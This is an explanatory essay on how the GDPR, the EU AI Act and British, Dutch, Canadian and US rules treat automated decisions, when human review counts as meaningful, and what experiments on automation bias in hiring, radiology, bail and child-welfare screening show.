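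One member then asked whether the authority was being less strict than the EU's Court of Justice. In a letter of 6 March 2025, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), the state secretary for justice saw no sign of this. The state secretary accepted that after SCHUFA even preparatory acts can count as automated decision-making, and argued that the Court and the authority both require more than token human involvement. This answered the question only in part, because the letter did not discuss when being selected is a significant effect in itself, which the lawyers and the authority had disagreed about.

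The authority's conditions were also hard to verify. It asked the tax administration about its selection tools and published the results in August 2025, in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). The tax administration was using more than a hundred tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Almost 15% involved no human. More than three quarters did, but the tax administration still had to establish whether that involvement was meaningful. Staff had chosen the selection criteria based on general experience for 40% of the tools, and based on statistical analysis for fewer than 10%.

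A process without human involvement can be lawful, since some automated results have no significant effect. But the authority could not establish whether the tax administration complied with Article 22, and it urgently requested a plan for testing every tool. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie op brief “Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the state secretary for taxation promised to deliver the plan by 1 December 2025 and to send it to parliament early in 2026, along with the authority's assessment. The government had meanwhile told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the rules on automated risk selection were not yet settled.

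### When being selected costs something

The Dutch dispute suggests a way to test the claim that selection only prepares a decision, which is to look at what happens to a person whom the software selects and an official then clears.

Suppose the benefits office stops recommending refusals and uses its score only to choose claims for investigation. A claim that scores 87 goes to an investigator, who takes eight weeks, finds nothing wrong and grants the benefit in full. The investigator decided the claim correctly. But the claimant went eight weeks without the money because of a selection that no person made, and an appeal against the grant would achieve nothing.

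If the office paid the benefit provisionally during the investigation, the claimant would lose much less, and describing the score as only preparing the decision would be far more accurate. An authority that wants to defend its selection tool as preparatory may therefore do better to reduce what people lose while they wait than to add another reviewer at the end.

Suspicion is harder to undo. One of the Ola drivers struggled to get the company to remove a fraud accusation, and couldn't defend himself properly because he didn't know what it was based on. Suspicion can also fall on particular groups. Çapkurt reports that an algorithm in Rotterdam marked welfare recipients as fraud risks, particularly young mothers and people with limited Dutch.

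The authority's point about correct assessments deserves a closer look. Take two groups of 1,000 taxpayers, and suppose that 100 people in each have made a mistake. Officials check half of one group and 5% of the other, at random within each group, and find every mistake in the returns they check:

| | Returns with a mistake | Share of returns checked | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 50% | 50 |
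| Group B | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Every correction is right and nobody pays more than they owe, but someone in group A who makes a mistake is still ten times as likely to have to pay for it. A driver caught speeding can't usually complain that other drivers got away with it, but the complaint is more reasonable if the police only patrol one neighbourhood.

If next year's rules count past corrections against people, they will affect 50 people in group A and only five in group B, although both groups made the same number of mistakes. The selection will then seem to confirm that group A is riskier. The authority accepted that a structural and substantially higher chance of corrections or investigations can become a significant effect, so it would probably object to this too. It would not object to a single check on someone who deducts mortgage costs for the first time, and "preparatory" seems a fair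 word for that check.

### A "preparatory task" under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its own rule about preparation. It imposes extra duties on high-risk AI systems, and its Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk, including filtering job applications and assessing whether people are eligible for public benefits. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

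- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of something a person has already done
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparation. If software translates 1,000 job applications, the recruiter still has to decide on all of them. If it also removes 900, it does part of the deciding, because the recruiter decides on only the remaining 100.

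A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which is another reason the employer can't rely on the argument that the filter only prepares the recruiter's shortlist. A filter that predicts how well each applicant would do the job is profiling them, however carefully the recruiter reads the shortlist. A ranking that makes the same prediction is also profiling them, even if it removes nobody. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that this matters "enormously" for recruitment and credit systems.

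Suppliers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exception, so much depends on how broadly they read "preparatory". In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation for comment in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly in the draft because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. According to another firm, Cuatrecasas, a system can't use the exception if it is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A supplier therefore couldn't avoid the rules by selling the ranking and the automatic rejection letters as separate products that work together. Freshfields adds that a component can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable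 and does strictly procedural or preparatory work.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

If a system is high-risk, the supplier and the employer have extra duties whether or not its output counts as a decision, so the classification doesn't settle who decided the 900 rejections. The AI Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and the European Commission points out that not all automated decision-making software does this. Only a few of the Dutch tax administration's tools used machine learning to set or weigh their criteria. A human-written rule that sends every first-time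 mortgage deduction to an official may therefore fall outside the Act, even though the Dutch data protection authority regards it as profiling and the resulting selection as a decision.

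## How much human involvement the law requires

An authority that has an officer confirm each refusal may hope to avoid the special rules for automated decisions. Whether this works depends partly on the jurisdiction, because legislators have defined the decisions they regulate in different ways. A five-second click by the officer can be enough to avoid the rules in one jurisdiction but not in another.

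### Seven formulas

Some of the formulas depend on what people do:

- Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".
- The UK's version, Articles 22A to 22D, covers significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement".
- Quebec's privacy legislation covers decisions "based exclusively on automated processing", whether or not they are significant.
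- California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. It does so if a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To be involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Others depend on what the software does:

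- The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers.
- Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covers AI systems that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in one. An output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and could alter the result.
- New York City's law on hiring software covers scores and recommendations that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

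Not all of these rules are settled law. California's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Colorado postponed its Act in 2025 while legislators argued about rewriting it, so the 2024 wording is a useful example of a formula but not a reliable guide to companies' current duties there. The British rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so a claimant whom a system refused in January 2026 would still rely on the old Article 22.

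Few of these laws would apply to a benefits office. California's regulations, for instance, cover businesses, and New York's law covers hiring and promotion. But all seven formulas can still be applied to the same facts. Suppose that in the five-second confirmation the officer looks only at the score, that nobody opens the file during the veto window, and that in the full review an officer sees the recommendation, reads the file and reaches their own conclusion.

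| Formula | Five-second confirmation | Veto window | Full review of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: "solely" | Probably applies | Applies | Doesn't apply, unless the score is itself the decision |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Quebec: "exclusively" | Unclear | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| California: replaces or substantially replaces | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
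| Canada: assists or replaces | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Colorado, 2024 text: substantial factor | Applies | Applies | Probably applies |
| New York City: substantially assists or replaces | Applies | Applies | Applies only if the output outweighs or overrules everything else |

The legal formulas give the same result for the veto window and mostly the same result for the five-second confirmation. They differ most on the careful officer. Canada's directive applies even if that officer would have refused the claim without the software, because the recommendation was there to assist. In the EU and the UK, the special rules on automated decisions don't apply to the refusal because of the officer's review.

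It is unclear how much human involvement takes a decision outside Quebec's rule. The rule uses "exclusively" where the English text of the GDPR uses "solely", and a literal reader could conclude that any click by a person is enough. But the French text of the GDPR also uses *exclusivement*, so the two rules may differ only in their English translations. A Quebec court would have good reason to adopt the European reading, though it wouldn't have to.

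That reading comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. Under these, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The UK has now put a similar idea into its legislation. California's rules are the most specific of the three about what the person has to do. They require the person to analyse other relevant information, which an officer who looks only at a score has not done, so the five-second confirmation is an easier case there.

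### What the British regulator counts as involvement

The UK legislation leaves "meaningful" undefined, and the ICO tries to fill the gap in its draft guidance. It says the person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
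- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

A benefits office can arrange authority, influence and training in advance, for example by writing the power to override into the job description and sending every officer on a course. But an officer has to assess the claim and take account of the data in every case. The quick officer looked only at the score and did neither, so even excellent training would not make that officer's involvement meaningful.

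An officer who reads the whole file and applies the law correctly, but doesn't know how the system arrived at a score of 87, doesn't meet the training criterion as written. Yet that officer plainly decided the claim, arguably more independently than a colleague who understands the software and relies on it. The criterion makes more sense for officers who give the score some weight, since they need to know when to distrust it.

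Human involvement may still count as meaningful if one criterion is not met. The ICO uses the words "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The draft says that organisations *must* ensure that involvement is active and not a token gesture, but that the person *should* meet the five criteria, which it describes as non-exhaustive. An authority could therefore argue that the careful officer's involvement was meaningful despite the missing training, but it would find it much harder to argue that an officer who assessed nothing was actively involved.

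The draft uses the word "must" for the timing of human involvement, which has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. In one example, a bank's system sets customers' credit limits in real time, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO says this lacks meaningful human involvement, however thorough the later review. The right to a later review is one of the safeguards for automated decisions, so it would be strange if offering it meant the decision had never been automated.

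Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some decisions won't receive one. If a supervisor can veto any of the hundred refusals due to go out at midnight but reads only five, the other 95 are still solely automated.

Entering data for the system to process doesn't count as involvement, and neither does designing the system. The planned assessment tool for Australia's disability scheme would probably do badly on this test, because staff would enter people's answers but couldn't amend the plan the tool produced.

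The draft also tells organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers may find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge. The benefits officer therefore has a harder task than an official who checks whether software has added up a claimant's savings correctly, since that official can redo the sum.

The guidance is still provisional. The consultation on the draft ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026", and *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which it will take into account when it enforces the law. The legislation also lets ministers make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement,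 which could settle some of the arguments sooner.

### What the Dutch regulator looks for

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025 after a consultation. The guidance groups the relevant factors under people, technology and design, process, and governance (*Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). It gives organisations questions to ask themselves, but explicitly leaves open when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly.

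Many of the questions in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), concern reviewers' working conditions. The draft also has sections on workload, routine, and the order in which the screen presents information. Time pressure or a confusing system can affect what a reviewer does, so an office can undermine human involvement even if it never tells reviewers to accept the recommendation. An officer who sees "refuse" before opening the file may judge the case differently from one who sees it afterwards, even though both can change the result.

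The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, emphasizes information that a reviewer can have and the software lacks. In its draft, an algorithm treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, and misinterprets an empty address field when the person's address is protected. A reviewer might quickly spot either mistake. But the authority says the decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other information matters.

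British and Dutch examples about lateness at work differ in emphasis. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO calls this meaningful involvement. In the Dutch example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

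The ICO's manager may only have checked that the clock's record was accurate. That check could reveal a faulty clock, but not a good excuse such as a dentist's appointment. The ICO would presumably expect the manager to consider an excuse if one came up, since its criteria include having discretion, but its example doesn't require the manager to look for one. The Dutch approach seems better suited to a benefits office, where the most important fact may be in a letter that the system never processed.

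The Dutch authority acknowledges that more information isn't always an improvement. A request for further documents can burden the claimant, and reviewers have biases too. An officer who reads the whole file because the claimant has a foreign name is using human discretion, but in a discriminatory way. The draft also warns that organisations can become so absorbed in arranging good human involvement that they overlook whether the decision itself is unethical.

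Even a reviewer with time, training and full information may not be free to use them. In another of the draft's examples, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. A reviewer there could meet most of the ICO's criteria on paper. Formal authority to change a decision means little if managers punish people for using it, and such an instruction might never appear in the documents an outsider sees.

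### Two cases about Uber's drivers

Regulators and courts can apply these tests most easily when nobody was involved. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. When Uber's systems flagged a driver for suspected fraud, they temporarily deactivated the account. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation or, if they persisted, a permanent one. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were off.

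The Dutch data protection authority found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" at Uber, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator, CNIL. CNIL was involved because the case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

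If those findings are correct, we learn little from the fine, whatever its size, about how much human involvement is enough. A process with no person in it is solely automated on any reading of "solely", and losing an income is plainly a significant effect.

An earlier case about Uber more closely resembles the benefits office. Uber notified drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and they had no personal contact with anyone at the company about it. The drivers asked Uber how it had reached its conclusions. Uber's duty to explain the logic depended on whether the decisions were automated, and Uber said its staff had reviewed them.

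The Amsterdam court that first heard the case accepted Uber's argument about its reviewers, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. The appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. The ruling was one of three linked judgments, another of which concerned Ola's fraud scores.

This is the harder case because Uber could point to human reviewers. The appeal court had to assess what they contributed, not just whether they were there, and two courts came to opposite conclusions about Uber's reviews. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes that human intervention can't be merely symbolic. According to the commentary, the court held that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but that the fourth hadn't sufficiently shown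 this.

A driver who gets a notice about fraud also can't know whether someone spent an hour on the account or two seconds. The company knows, or could find out, which is one reason regulators ask for records of human involvement. Winning the appeal didn't immediately solve the drivers' problem either. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling in the case of two drivers, and the drivers' union involved put the penalties at €584,000 (ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

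Uber disputes the Dutch authority's account of the facts, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters). The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. If Uber can show on appeal that staff reviewed the permanent deactivations for low ratings, the court will have to decide, as in the 2023 Uber case, whether those reviews were more than a formality.

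Human review helps Uber less with the temporary suspensions. If the software blocks an account at once and an employee looks at it the next day, the driver loses a day's work before anyone considers the case. Under the ICO's approach to timing, that review comes too late. Uber's better argument might be that the suspensions were usually brief, as it told Reuters, and so not significant enough for Article 22. For a driver who pays rent from each week's fares, that may depend on how long the suspension lasted.

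Uber also says the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers deactivated for suspected fraud. It is relevant to the size of the fine but not to whether the decisions were automated, because Article 22 protects each person separately.

### Paying for a token human

Many people object that a "solely" test rewards organisations for adding a human who makes no difference. This might be tempting because it takes far less staff time than proper review. If a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims a day, one officer spending five seconds on each can confirm every refusal in under an hour and a half. If a proper review takes twenty minutes, the office needs about 44 full-time officers.

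An office that employs the one officer can then claim that its refusals aren't solely automated. If nobody challenges this, claimants lose the safeguards that apply to solely automated decisions, such as the right to have a person intervene. They would be better off without the officer, because they could then demand that a person look at their file.

Token human involvement does not stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated under the EU guidelines, the UK legislation or the Amsterdam appeal ruling. But a claimant has to suspect that the officer did nothing, and then show it. The objection that organisations can evade the rule by adding a token human is therefore more about detection than about the meaning of "solely". It is still a serious objection, because organisations have a reason to break a rule when they are unlikely to be caught.

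Some evidence suggests that organisations describe their systems in ways that keep them outside the rules. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, though 10% of large firms did. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, notes that many organisations instead classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It infers that true automated decision-making is uncommon because many systems retain some human involvement.

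That inference doesn't follow, because human involvement isn't always *meaningful*, and the label an organisation gives its software doesn't show whether it is. The same document cites research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The organisations were describing their own checks, and the benefits office with one officer could truthfully say that it checks every output.

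A law that covered all automated decision-making would apply to far more systems than one limited to fully autonomous systems. A Bank of England survey found that 55% of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The survey evidently used the term more broadly than the UK GDPR does. The disputed cases are systems that involve automated decision-making but are not fully autonomous.

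One response is to use a broader formula, such as Canada's, so that the rules still apply when a person is added to the process. The usual objection is that broad formulas also cover ordinary software. A spreadsheet that totals a claimant's savings, a search tool that finds last year's claim and a calculator all assist an officer's judgement. If every such tool required notices and assessments, offices would spend a lot of time on paperwork about software that nobody worries about, and claimants would probably learn to ignore the notices.

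California's regulations and Colorado's 2024 Act both exempt calculators and spreadsheets, but only if these don't do what the law's main formula describes. This condition is sensible because someone can build a risk score in a spreadsheet. But it also means that the list of exemptions doesn't settle any difficult case, since you have to go back to the formula to know whether a spreadsheet is exempt.

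New York City narrowed its law's broad wording with a rule about weight, so an employer that can't avoid the law by adding a token human reviewer can try adding a token criterion or changing the weights. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and work experience and a written test 30% each. The law applies because the score counts for more than either of the other criteria. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for experience and 33% for the test, the law may no longer apply, although the score still counts for about a third of the result and may decide who gets an interview.

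Canada's directive handles the objection about ordinary software better because it imposes fewer duties on low-impact systems. It covers a wide range of systems and sorts them into four levels by likely impact. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Since the directive covers both kinds of system, a department can't avoid it by adding an officer.

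But the problem of the quick officer returns at the higher levels. If a person must make the final decision, someone has to determine whether pressing Confirm after five seconds counts as making it. A broad formula prevents organisations from avoiding all of the protections by adding a token human, but whenever a rule depends on what the human did, organisations have a reason to exaggerate that person's role.

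Whether organisations add a token human reviewer depends on what they gain by it as well as on the law's wording. The EU bans solely automated decisions with a few exceptions, so an organisation outside those exceptions needs a human involved to operate lawfully. The UK has dropped the general ban, so a token reviewer there usually only lets an organisation avoid the safeguards required for automated decisions. The UK's looser rule may therefore lead to fewer token reviewers, though it also leads to more decisions with no reviewer. The incentive to add one remains stronger for decisions that use sensitive data, because the UK's conditions for those are tighter.

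An office could also remove the temptation by giving the safeguards to everyone. The ICO advises this when an organisation can't reliably tell which people a decision will affect significantly. Similarly, an office with both careful and quick officers could let every claimant ask for a real review if it can't tell who got one. That would cost less than employing 44 officers, as long as most claimants didn't ask.

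### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment would have replaced the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make one. It would also have stated that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

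The statement about human alternatives was the more important change. Under the present wording, an organisation can rely on a contract only if the automated decision is *necessary* for it. A customer can argue that a bank doesn't need software to refuse a loan, because bank employees made such decisions long before software existed. The Commission's text would have ruled out that argument. Replacing the right with a list of permitted cases would have changed less, because decisions outside the list would still be forbidden, and the Court of Justice already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

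PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers required automatic deactivation. It would still have had to show that deactivating drivers this way was in some sense necessary for the contract, and the finding that it hadn't properly informed drivers would not have changed.

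The amendment would have changed very little for the benefits officer. A benefits authority normally relies on legislation, not a contract, and the Commission kept the word "solely" without explaining how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The amendment might have given private companies less reason to hire token reviewers, because it would have made automation easier to justify. The British reform may have had a similar effect.

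The Council removed the amendment from its draft of the package, but the Commission's original proposal could still return during negotiations with the European Parliament. The 2016 wording remains in force until those negotiations end.

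## Whether people judge for themselves when shown a recommendation

Regulators want to know whether a reviewer really assessed a case. Researchers often study whether the outcome would have been different without the recommendation, because that is easier to measure. Their results vary widely. In a recent hiring experiment, people followed biased advice almost regardless of what it recommended, while judges in a Wisconsin county rejected about half of the recommendations to impose cash bail.

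### Choosing between equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened CVs for 16 occupations. Each scenario had five candidates. Two were White, two belonged to one other racial group, and the fifth clearly lacked the qualifications. The researchers had matched the first four for quality. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

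The first scenario came without advice. The other three came with simulated recommendations, some of which copied the racial bias that the researchers had measured in real language models. For the better-paid jobs, these were the estimated chances that a participant favoured the White candidates:

| Recommendations | Chance of favouring White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
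| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 25% |
| No White candidates | 9% |

One way to tell the careful benefits officer from the quick one is to imagine the same claim with the opposite recommendation. Although each participant saw bias in only one direction, this experiment comes close to running that test with real people, and reversing the recommendation nearly reversed the result.

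The participants still made decisions on Mele's account, because they faced an open question and settled it. The CVs gave them little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, and accepting a suggestion is a sensible way to break a tie. But the recommendations largely determined the racial balance of the shortlist, and a discrimination claim would be about that balance.

The experiment also didn't test whether people would follow advice to interview someone unqualified, because the simulated system never recommended the fifth candidate. (Participants picked that candidate in 15% of trials anyway, and Wilson and colleagues left those trials out.)

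Participants' opinions of the advice poorly predicted its effect on them. People who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for the better-paid jobs when the system recommended only non-White candidates. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when extreme advice matched racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. A reviewer who sincerely says "I don't pay much attention to the score" may therefore be wrong.

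### What an agreement rate leaves out

People who agree with a recommendation haven't necessarily relied on it. Suppose two people each confirm 95 of 100 recommendations, an override rate of 5%. One might have reached all 95 results without seeing the recommendations, and the other only 60.

To measure a recommendation's influence, and not just agreement with it, you have to compare what an officer did with what the same officer would have done without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write D(1) for the decision a person makes with a recommendation and D(0) for the one they would make without it. Influence is then the share of cases in which D(1) and D(0) differ. If the system proposes refusal, there are four possibilities:

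| Officer alone would | Officer who sees "refuse" | In the log | Did the recommendation change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuses | agreement | No |
| grant | refuses | agreement | Yes |
| grant | grants | override | No |
| refuse | grants | override | Yes |

The last row may look odd, but it could happen if an officer distrusts the system enough to react against it.

Some research still relies on the weaker measure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice) by how often participants agreed with the AI. On its own, that figure does not separate the cases in the first two rows of the table.

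Nobody can observe both D(1) and D(0) for the same claim, because an officer either has seen the recommendation or hasn't. Researchers therefore compare groups of similar cases, preferably after withholding the recommendation from some at random. An office that turns its system on for every claim loses that comparison. As *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) points out, once people and software work together, nobody sees what either would have done alone.

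A person can be influenced by a recommendation and still make the decision. Seeing "Refuse" on the screen might prompt an officer to reread the file and notice a bank statement they had missed. The recommendation changed the result, but the officer decided the claim. An officer who confirms recommendations out of habit might confirm a refusal that they would also have reached by reading the file. That officer made no decision, even though the recommendation didn't change the result. Figures on influence can show that people tend to judge for themselves over many cases, but they can't show whether someone did so in a particular case.

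### Doctors who see wrong advice

A mammogram can be read correctly or incorrectly, whereas there is little to get wrong when judging CVs of equal quality. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

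| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include this comparison, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

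These results are strong evidence that the recommendations influenced the doctors and made them less accurate, but weaker evidence that the doctors didn't decide. One radiologist might copy the suggested category, while another might study the image with that category in mind and see signs of it that aren't there. Both would give the same wrong answer, but only the second would have made a judgement about the patient.

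The evidence on language models is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians followed a model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises an earlier experiment in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. If the physicians had simply adopted its answers, they should have done about as well as it did. They may instead have used their own judgement, which made them less accurate.

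*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. To find out whether doctors were copying its assessments, the researchers checked whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

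The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's output. It is good evidence that the chatbot had no large effect on what doctors wrote. But if the chatbot's assessments resembled what doctors would have written anyway, doctors could have copied them with no detectable effect.

### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on officials with real power over people comes from an older trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court hearing, a judge must choose between cash bail, which requires the arrested person to deposit money before release, and a "signature bond", which doesn't. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool, uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

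The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case, but gave it to the judge in only a random half of them. They could therefore see how often judges "agreed" with recommendations they had never seen. The analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues covers 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data, and their counts give these rates:

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
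| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, where the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, where the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judges matched the formula in 75.5% of cases when they saw its recommendation, but they would have matched it in about 70% without seeing it. The recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% alone doesn't show that the judges were deferring to the formula.

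That figure is the smallest share of outcomes that the recommendation can have changed, leaving aside sampling error. If seeing the recommendation never led a judge who would have agreed with it to decide otherwise, it changed about one outcome in eighteen, or roughly a fifth of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed. If it did have that effect in some cases, it must have brought judges into agreement in more, and the average shows only the difference. In principle it could have changed about half of all outcomes, but only if judges reacted against the formula remarkably often.

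The formula led to more cash bail where it recommended cash bail and less where it didn't. These effects cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, and a court's total bail figures alone would not have shown either effect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the recommendation didn't significantly improve their accuracy, measured by whether they imposed cash bail on people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a new crime. They also didn't find that it made judges better at knowing when to overrule it. The formula alone would have been less accurate than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have attended court and committed no new crime without it.

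The trial supports the claim that judges generally decided these cases themselves, though it does not show that they decided well. Their decisions depended largely on something other than the recommendation, and they rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations they saw.

The first analysis had also found little overall effect, but a small average effect can hide a larger one for a particular group. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, saw tentative signs that the tool made judges more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

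Other research on courts supports the same conclusion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and found modest effects, frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. One study they discuss, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that the influence of recommendations on sentencing faded over time. One would expect it to grow if judges were getting into the habit of confirming them.

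The judges in the same study were plainly making their own decisions, though not always good ones. They departed from the recommendations partly according to age, employment, marital status and race, and their departures led to longer sentences for Black people.

### Screeners and wrong scores

A fault in a child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what hotline workers do when a score is wrong. The workers decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20. If its separate score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

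It later turned out that the system had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by recording zeros in place of data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers' decisions had changed markedly when the county introduced the tool, so they had not been ignoring it. They seem to have used the score together with other information, as they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, summarising the research, emphasises that workers could find the correct history in the county's data even when the tool had got it wrong.

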